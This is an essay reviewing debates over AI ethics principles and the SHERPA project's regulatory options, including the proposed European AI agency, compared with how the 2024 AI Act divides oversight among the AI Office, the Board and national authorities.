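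Their most persuasive example is the people who prepare training data. Suppose an insurer commissions a system that estimates the cost of car repairs from photographs, and checks it for fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. The system passes because the estimates are equally accurate for all groups of customers, the photographs are stored securely, customers get an explanation, and a named manager answers for mistakes. These checks all concern the customers. Someone who asked how the system was made would also find the people who outlined dents in thousands of photographs through a platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Rességuier and Rodrigues describe such workers as extremely poorly paid and without social security.

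"Justice" can cover these workers too, as a defender of principles could point out, but only if somebody thinks to apply it to them, and nothing on the list prompts anyone to do so. Even a detailed list can miss them. The SHERPA project's guidelines, which Lundgren (2023) quotes at length in *In defense of ethical guidelines*, contain over 70 requirements. Under one of them, organisations that use a system internally must inform and involve "impacted workers" in advance. That would cover the insurer's claims staff, whose jobs may change, but not the people who labelled the photographs.

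Some of the article's other examples are weaker. White men are over-represented in health data, and police data reflect past injustice. Both facts matter, but developers who follow a principle of fairness should already be looking for them.

Noticing the labellers does not settle what the insurer owes them. Rességuier and Rodrigues deliberately leave such questions to the people in the situation. They want to strengthen those people's ability to work out the right thing to do. They call this ability "normative capacity", a term from the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem. Part of their motive is practical, since a participant from a large technology company had warned SIENNA about ethicists "coming on high horse" to tell engineers what to do.

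The article ends with 48 recommendations for six groups. Ethicists should learn how engineers collect and clean data, and should include precarious workers in impact assessments. Companies should bring social scientists into their projects and be honest about what their products cannot do. Developers should consider not building a system if its problems are too severe. Policymakers should protect whistle-blowers and encourage or require assessments before, during and after a system's use. Public funders should pay for research on AI's social effects, and teachers of science and engineering should use real cases of harm.

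This list adds to the excess of lists it was meant to address, and it is repetitive because five of the six groups receive the same warning that technology cannot solve every social problem. Still, most of the items name an action and someone to take it, unlike a principle such as "AI should be fair."

### Are principles useless?

Munn goes much further than Rességuier and Rodrigues. He argues that AI principles are meaningless, because nobody agrees on what words like "fairness" require; isolated, because the industry and the courses that train its engineers largely ignore ethics; and toothless, a point for which he cites the 2020 article. He also cites an experiment in which telling software developers and students to consider their professional code of ethics made no discernible difference compared with a control group. He concludes that principles are a dangerous distraction that takes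 money and people away from work on systems of oppression and on accuracy and auditing.

Munn defines ethics as "a set of moral principles", following two dictionaries. Under this definition, if the principles are useless, so is ethics. Rességuier and Rodrigues reject the definition, so they can accept most of his evidence and still defend ethics.

Lundgren replied to Munn by defending the guidelines, arguing that they are young and improving. In Lundgren's view, a good guideline need not prescribe technical solutions, as long as it is clear enough for a non-ethicist to tell whether a developer has met it. Lundgren also has a good argument for leaving the top-level principles vague. If a trait is more common in one group than in another and no system can predict it perfectly, a risk score cannot both mean the same probability for members of each group and make mistakes equally often in each.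 Both are sensible measures of fairness, so someone has to choose between them, and the right choice may differ between a hospital and a police force. A guideline can keep the general word "fairness" while requiring developers to make the choice and disclose it.

Choosing well requires knowledge of the context, so Lundgren's argument supports the 2021 article as much as it answers Munn. The evidence for guidelines is weaker than the many quotations suggest. Most of the quotations come from the SHERPA guidelines, which Lundgren co-wrote, and they show what a careful guideline contains but not whether anyone follows it. One requirement is that companies establish a culture that "strongly promotes ethical behavior", which a company with a bad culture is unlikely to do.

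More recent defenders look to medicine. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025), which calls criticisms like Munn's unfair, recalls the early days of principles in applied ethics. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a framework for chatbots with humanlike manners, builds on the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed for medicine: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. On this view, an abstract principle should be narrowed until it sets definite requirements for a particular context, rather than dropped. Rességuier and Rodrigues treat the same history as a warning, because critics in bioethics found that the four principles were too abstract and paid too little attention to particulars.

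The comparison with medicine may also make AI look better than it is. Drawing on the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, Alpsancar (2023) argues in *What is AI Ethics?* that doctors share a professional identity and the aim of promoting health, that they work under strict regulation, and that it is usually clear who is accountable for a decision. Software developers have much less of this. Even a carefully specified principle could therefore guide a hospital but achieve nothing in a software company.

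Van Maanen would rather start from questions about particular cases. The model is casuistry, an old method of moral reasoning that compares a hard case with clearer ones. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin revived it after serving on a US commission on research with human subjects in the 1970s. The commission's members came from very different backgrounds, but they could usually agree on what to do in a specific case, even though they disagreed about the principles behind their decisions.

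Casuistry, which reasons by comparing cases, offers a next step that the 2021 article lacks. Once the insurer has noticed the people who label photographs, it could compare them with garment workers in a clothing brand's supply chain, whom many people already think the brand should protect. But it could also compare them with well-paid freelancers who choose their own hours. Casuists have long had a reputation for laxity, and a company judging its own case will be tempted to pick the comparison that costs it least.

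### A company that does not want to be restrained

Attention helps even less if a company sees the harm and carries on. Rességuier and Rodrigues cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers thought it important to consider the consequences of new technologies, and 81% of those in AI wanted more opportunities to assess their products' effects. They take this as a sign that developers already have an ethical sensitivity worth building on. The survey also suggests that a lack of attention is not the main problem. Munn cites interviews at five companies in which every participant acknowledged that ethics was important but said their AI development did not take it into account.

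The obstacles seem to lie in how companies make decisions. Even an attentive ethicist constrains managers no more than a list of principles does if they can overrule the ethicist. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes ethics washing as a state in which ethics is reduced to pages about values while product plans and release dates determine what happens. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) criticises research on AI ethics for neglecting these organisational pressures, and treats the weakening of ethical authority inside companies as a governance problem.

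Attention can still have an effect through people with some power over the company. When Google was developing AI for Project Maven, a US military drone programme, its employees protested, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract. Rességuier and Rodrigues use the case to argue for protecting whistle-blowers and unions. Coghlan and colleagues add that the protesters appealed to Google's public pledge not to "be evil". This counts in favour of principles, because even a very vague one gave employees a standard by which to criticise their employer. After the protests Google promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise from its principles in February 2025.

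Coghlan and colleagues, who want AI guidelines to protect animals, list the 2020 article among the critiques of guidelines. They also cite it for the point that people can discuss what voluntary guidelines should contain while pressing for enforceable law. This reading fits the article's division of work, but it makes the authors sound friendlier to guidelines than they were when they described AI ethics as "trapped" in principles. Coghlan and colleagues expect that many companies, perhaps most, will take animals seriously only if the law requires it. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) proposes a similar division, with principles as one part of binding regulation and closer attention to developers' small daily choices where governance is voluntary.

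Renewed attention can show legislators, employees and the public which harms to act on, but it cannot restrain an unwilling company by itself, and the 2020 article gives no reason to expect it to. Rodrigues's work on binding rules for AI is consistent with this view.

### Codes with enforcement

The 2020 article is harder to reconcile with Rodrigues's October 2022 talk, in which she asked for ethics codes that include monitoring and enforcement. Such a code is very like a law, and the article had criticised AI ethics for imitating law.

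Rességuier's later work offers a way to reconcile them. In *The need for an interdisciplinary approach to AI research* (2023), she separated ethical norms from the continuing process of attention and reflection that produces and changes them. She argued that confusing the two weakens both, because the norms become easy to manipulate and the reflection becomes superficial and ignores context. In *Research ethics frameworks for artificial intelligence* (2024), she proposed ways to strengthen each. Norms should be enforceable, for example by withdrawing funding, which is possible in the EU's Horizon Europe programme. Reflection could take the form of a statement about a project's effects on society, or discussions with an expert at several stages. She was content to call the enforced norms "soft law", so by then she objected to law-like ethics only when it had no force and left no room for thought.

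Rodrigues's talk fits this account well, since enforcement falls under norms and her request for wider and repeated ethics reviews falls under attention. But the account is Rességuier's, and Rodrigues may never have minded ethics that resembles law, as long as it works, given her own earlier work on privacy seals.

A research ethics committee can have teeth in both senses, because it can ask who labelled the photographs and refuse approval until it gets a satisfactory answer. Resseguier and Ufert (2024), in *AI research ethics is in its infancy*, call ethics review a powerful but underdeveloped way of making AI ethics effective in research. Haidar (2026), in *Ethics without teeth?*, distinguishes declarative, procedural and institutionalised ethics by how enforceable they are. A published list of principles is declarative, while a committee that can stop a project is much closer to institutionalised.

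Such committees mostly review work at universities and in publicly funded projects. A company that builds the insurer's system with its own money may never have to submit it to one, and the AI Act largely exempts research and development before a system goes on the market. In 2021 Rességuier and Rodrigues recommended that companies create their own committees and that policymakers encourage this. But if policymakers only encourage it, each company can still choose the members and ignore their advice, and the committees could be as powerless as Google's council.

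## The SHERPA project and the case for a European AI agency

SHERPA, SIENNA's sister project, had 11 partners from six European countries, according to CORDIS, including companies, standards bodies, ethics committees and artists. Bernd Stahl, then at De Montfort University in Leicester, coordinated them. The partners began with case studies of how AI was used in fields such as insurance, farming and city government. They also ran interviews and a large online survey, then drafted proposals.

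Rodrigues worked mainly on regulation in SHERPA. *Report of Interview Analysis* (Iordanou, Christodoulou and Antoniou, 2020) names Trilateral as the leader of two tasks, which were to review the options for regulating AI and to draft terms of reference for a new regulator. Rodrigues is the first author of the main report from each task. She also co-wrote an article on smart electricity grids, which CORDIS's *Shaping the ethical dimensions of smart information systems (SIS)* lists among the project's publications.

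### Collecting and judging the options

The team began by gathering existing proposals from elected officials, regulators, researchers, campaign groups and others, and added some from SIENNA and SHERPA itself. In 2019 Trilateral set these out in a scoping paper, with Rodrigues as the contact. In the accompanying call for feedback, *Exploring regulatory options for SIS*, SHERPA asked whether the list was complete, whether it missed anything relevant to the EU, which options had no real chance, and what other criteria the team should use. Readers had until 20 September to email Rodrigues.

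SHERPA drew its criteria from regulatory impact assessment, in which officials estimate the effects of a rule before adopting it, and from the Commission's guidance for better lawmaking. The team revised the criteria after testing them on two options in July 2019. The researchers planned to examine each option's advantages, risks and obstacles, any past successes or failures, and its effects on the people involved. The published verdicts depend on whether a proposal is feasible, whether politics and markets would sustain it, and whether it could survive changes in technology and policy.

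Rodrigues, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues (2020) published the results in *D3.3 Report on regulatory options*. Björn Lundgren, who later defended ethics guidelines against Munn, was one of the five authors. The report counted almost anything as a regulatory option, including laws, new bodies and technical tools, but left out well-established legislation. This kept the list manageable, but it also excluded spending more on enforcing the laws Europe already had, an obvious alternative to a new regulator.

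Seven of the proposals were for regulators. *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) repeats the verdicts on them in an annex. Four of the seven show how the method worked.

The boldest proposal, made in the United States in 2017, was for an "FDA for algorithms", modelled on the agency that approves medicines. It would sort algorithms by complexity and potential for harm, and keep some off the market until trials had shown them to be safe and effective. The advantages were central expertise and quick responses to new products. The problems included funding, slower innovation and the difficulty of deciding how strict to be. The researchers concluded that such an agency would need secure funding, deep technical expertise and clear triggers for a review.

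A less ambitious American idea was to have the existing Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, regulate robots. The researchers judged this feasible because the commission already regulated many kinds of business and had adapted to new technologies since 1914. But it cannot approve medical devices, cars or aircraft, so it could not review some of the most dangerous robots before they went on sale.

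SHERPA's stakeholder board, a group of about 30 outside advisers, suggested an EU task force of existing regulators. The task force could give companies consistent answers across Europe, but its members would have other jobs, and it might duplicate the work of EU agencies. Its prospects depended on political will.

The European Commission preferred a network of national authorities, which it outlined in a White Paper in February 2020. The network received one of the most favourable verdicts, but much of the support for that verdict comes from the White Paper itself. The annex counts the network as sustainable partly because the Commission wrote that it "should establish close links" with other authorities, but this expresses the Commission's hope and can't show that the network would last.

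### A "smart mix"

Trilateral condensed the findings into a policy brief, SHERPA's *Moving forward on regulating AI and big data in Europe*, which sorted possible actions under the headings STOP, WATCH and GO. The literature the team reviewed mostly favoured harmonised rules, ideally above the national level. Industry accepted that some regulation was necessary but disagreed about how much it should regulate itself. The brief recommended a "smart mix" of technical measures, standards, law and ethics, and warned that poorly thought-out laws could make the risks worse.

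For a system that ranks job applicants, the law can forbid discrimination, a standard can specify how to test for it, and a technical log can let an inspector check the results. An ethics review can consider whether the employer should rank people this way at all. The four work well together, but the brief is vague about what happens when they conflict or when a company prefers the cheapest. SHERPA's later recommendation, *Regulatory Framework*, is firmer and calls for mandatory EU rules, enforced both before and after a system goes into use.

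For high-risk AI, the brief asked for "super-secure" systems wherever serious harm to people's rights was likely, especially to children, minorities and the elderly. It makes sense to treat riskier systems more strictly, as the AI Act also does. But "security" is an odd word for this. The brief uses it to mean reliability and resilience, and a badly designed benefits system can reliably refuse the wrong people.

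### The proposed agency

SIENNA had already recommended an EU agency for AI in July 2020. That October, *D3.6 Feasibility of a new regulator* (Rodrigues, Santiago and colleagues, 2020) set out what the agency might look like. The 2022 article developed the proposal for an academic audience. Stahl is its first author, followed by Rodrigues, Nicole Santiago of Trilateral and Kevin Macnish of the consultancy Sopra Steria.

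The main argument for a new agency was that responsibility for AI was scattered. In June 2021 neither the EU nor any member state had a regulator specifically for AI, and national governments mostly relied on sector regulators, such as those for finance. Judging an AI system takes technical, legal and ethical knowledge, which a single agency could bring together. An independent regulator could also demand access to the details of algorithms, and might back its findings with a public mark of quality. Such a mark would resemble the privacy seals Rodrigues had studied earlier.

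Stahl and colleagues gave the agency 13 functions, from recommending changes in the law to running an alert system for AI that endangers life or health. It would have mainly "soft law" powers, so it could advise, recommend and set benchmarks but not make binding rules. National authorities would still handle enforcement. These limited powers are a surprising proposal from people who had criticised AI ethics as toothless.

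The proposed structure followed that of existing EU agencies. The European Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, would appoint a management board, with the Council choosing one more member than each of the others. The Commission would also have a non-voting representative. An executive board would prepare opinions and guidelines for the management board to adopt, and a director would run the agency day to day. Three standing committees would deal with science and technology, the concerns of industry and civil society, and risk and conformity assessment. A network would connect the agency to national authorities and EU bodies such as Europol and the data protection board.

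The evidence for this design comes mostly from consultation. Thirteen members of the stakeholder board discussed a first draft online in March 2020, and five experts joined a focus group in June. Ten more experts, including policymakers, a member of parliament and people from industry, commented on a revised draft in August and September. The team also studied the founding rules of existing agencies. Iordanou and colleagues separately report six interviews, with questions supplied by Trilateral, on the regulatory options and the new regulator.

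These groups were small, and some of the participants already advised SHERPA. They could improve a draft, but they could not show that Europe needed the agency, and not all of them thought it did. One of the nine people who completed the focus group questionnaire called a new regulator undesirable because its target was too fuzzy. The respondent wrote that people had worried about big data three years earlier, were now worrying about AI, and would soon have another name for it. Stahl and colleagues partly answered this objection by proposing to let the agency revise its definition of AI as the technology changed.

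They took the objections to a new regulator seriously and listed many of them. The AI industry might capture the agency, small firms might struggle to comply, its approval might give false assurance about a harmful system, and it could take on more and more tasks. Some of the design responds to these worries. SHERPA's *A European Agency for AI* (2020), a briefing by Trilateral, asked for guaranteed funding to protect the agency's independence and a public evaluation every five years, after which the Parliament could propose closing the agency if it was no longer justified.

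The hardest objection to a European AI agency is that it would overlap with existing regulators. A hospital's diagnostic system already falls under medical device law and data protection law, and a third authority might add only paperwork. Stahl and colleagues replied that the agency should complement the others, and that the Commission should carry out a full impact assessment to find the gaps. That is sensible, but it leaves the central question to a later study. The briefing also urged the EU to put the agency into the coming AI law and start it as soon as possible, even as a pilot, though it would have been hard to do both this and a full impact assessment properly.

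### What the AI Act set up

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, proposed a much smaller body, the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Commission would chair it, and its members would be national authorities and the EU's data protection supervisor. It would have the equivalent of five full-time staff. Stahl and colleagues wanted the board to be more independent of the Commission, with wider tasks, permanent seats for outside groups and written operating principles.

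The final Act of 2024 divides the work among several bodies. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities enforce most of the rules for other systems. The Board, with one representative from each member state, coordinates and advises. The middle column below shows Stahl and colleagues' judgement of the 2021 draft.

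| Function of the proposed agency | In the 2021 draft Board? | Under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changes to the law | Yes | The Board gives opinions; the Commission reviews the Act |
| Identify red lines | Partly | The Act bans certain practices itself; the Commission reviews the list yearly |
| Issue general guidance | Yes | The Commission publishes guidelines, with advice from the Board |
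| Set benchmarks for enforcement | No | No close equivalent, though the Act sets maximum fines |
| Advise EU bodies and national authorities | Yes | The Board and the AI Office |
| Run a risk alert system | No | Providers report serious incidents to national authorities; a scientific panel can alert the AI Office to risks from general-purpose models |
| Coordinate national authorities | Possibly | The Board |
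| Develop criteria for risk and conformity assessment | Possibly | The Act sets the requirements; European standards bodies supply technical detail |
| Monitor conformity assessment | Partly | National authorities oversee the assessing bodies |
| Promote public dialogue and training | Yes | An advisory forum includes industry, civil society and academia |
| Fit in with other EU programmes | Yes | The Commission and the Board |
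| Promote sandboxes, where firms test AI under supervision | Yes | Each member state must provide at least one, alone or with others |
| Promote the EU's approach abroad | Possibly | The Commission, with advice from the Board |

Most of the functions therefore exist, but in different bodies. The final Board is also closer than the draft to what Stahl and colleagues wanted, because a member state chairs it and the advisory forum and scientific panel bring in outsiders. This does not show that Stahl and colleagues influenced the Act. The Parliament had called for an EU agency in 2017. In 2023 it proposed making the AI Office an independent body with its own legal personality, but the member states and the Commission did not accept that in the final text.

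The Act went further than the SHERPA proposal on enforcement. The Commission can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The proposed agency could have done neither. EU case law limits how much discretion the institutions can delegate to outside bodies, so an independent agency might have struggled to get such powers. The drawback is that the AI Office answers to the Commission, which also promotes the European AI industry and negotiates with the governments of countries where the largest developers are based.

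National oversight looks weaker. Article 77 of the Act lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and ombuds institutions, obtain documents about high-risk systems. An equality body could use this power to investigate an algorithm that wrongly stops people's benefits. In an April speech, *Privacy Symposium Conference 2026*, Rautio (2026), director of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, said that many of these bodies must take on the work without more money or staff. They also share responsibilities with many others, which is the fragmentation the SHERPA team wanted to reduce. Rautio's agency does some of what the proposed AI agency would have done. It is helping the AI Office write a template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, and it has joined the committee that develops technical standards for the Act.

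The Act takes effect in stages. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, while the Commission's power to fine the developers of those models was due a year later. The Act originally scheduled most of the rules for high-risk systems for August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices for August 2027. The Commission then proposed a new timetable as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* dates to 19 November 2025. Under the proposal, the start of the high-risk rules would depend on the availability of standards, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. According to Rautio, the Parliament was working on the proposal in April 2026.

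The same proposal would expand the AI Office's role to include supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when one company makes both, as well as AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines. That would concentrate more expertise and power at EU level, as Stahl and colleagues wanted, but inside the Commission.

The case for a separate agency has therefore become narrower. In 2020 its supporters could point to the lack of any European body for AI, but now they have to show that the AI Office is too weak or too close to the Commission. In *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, Pavlidis (2025) asks whether a stronger supranational agency is still warranted. The Act requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. Under the SHERPA briefing's proposal, the Parliament would have evaluated the new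 agency, with help from an independent expert.
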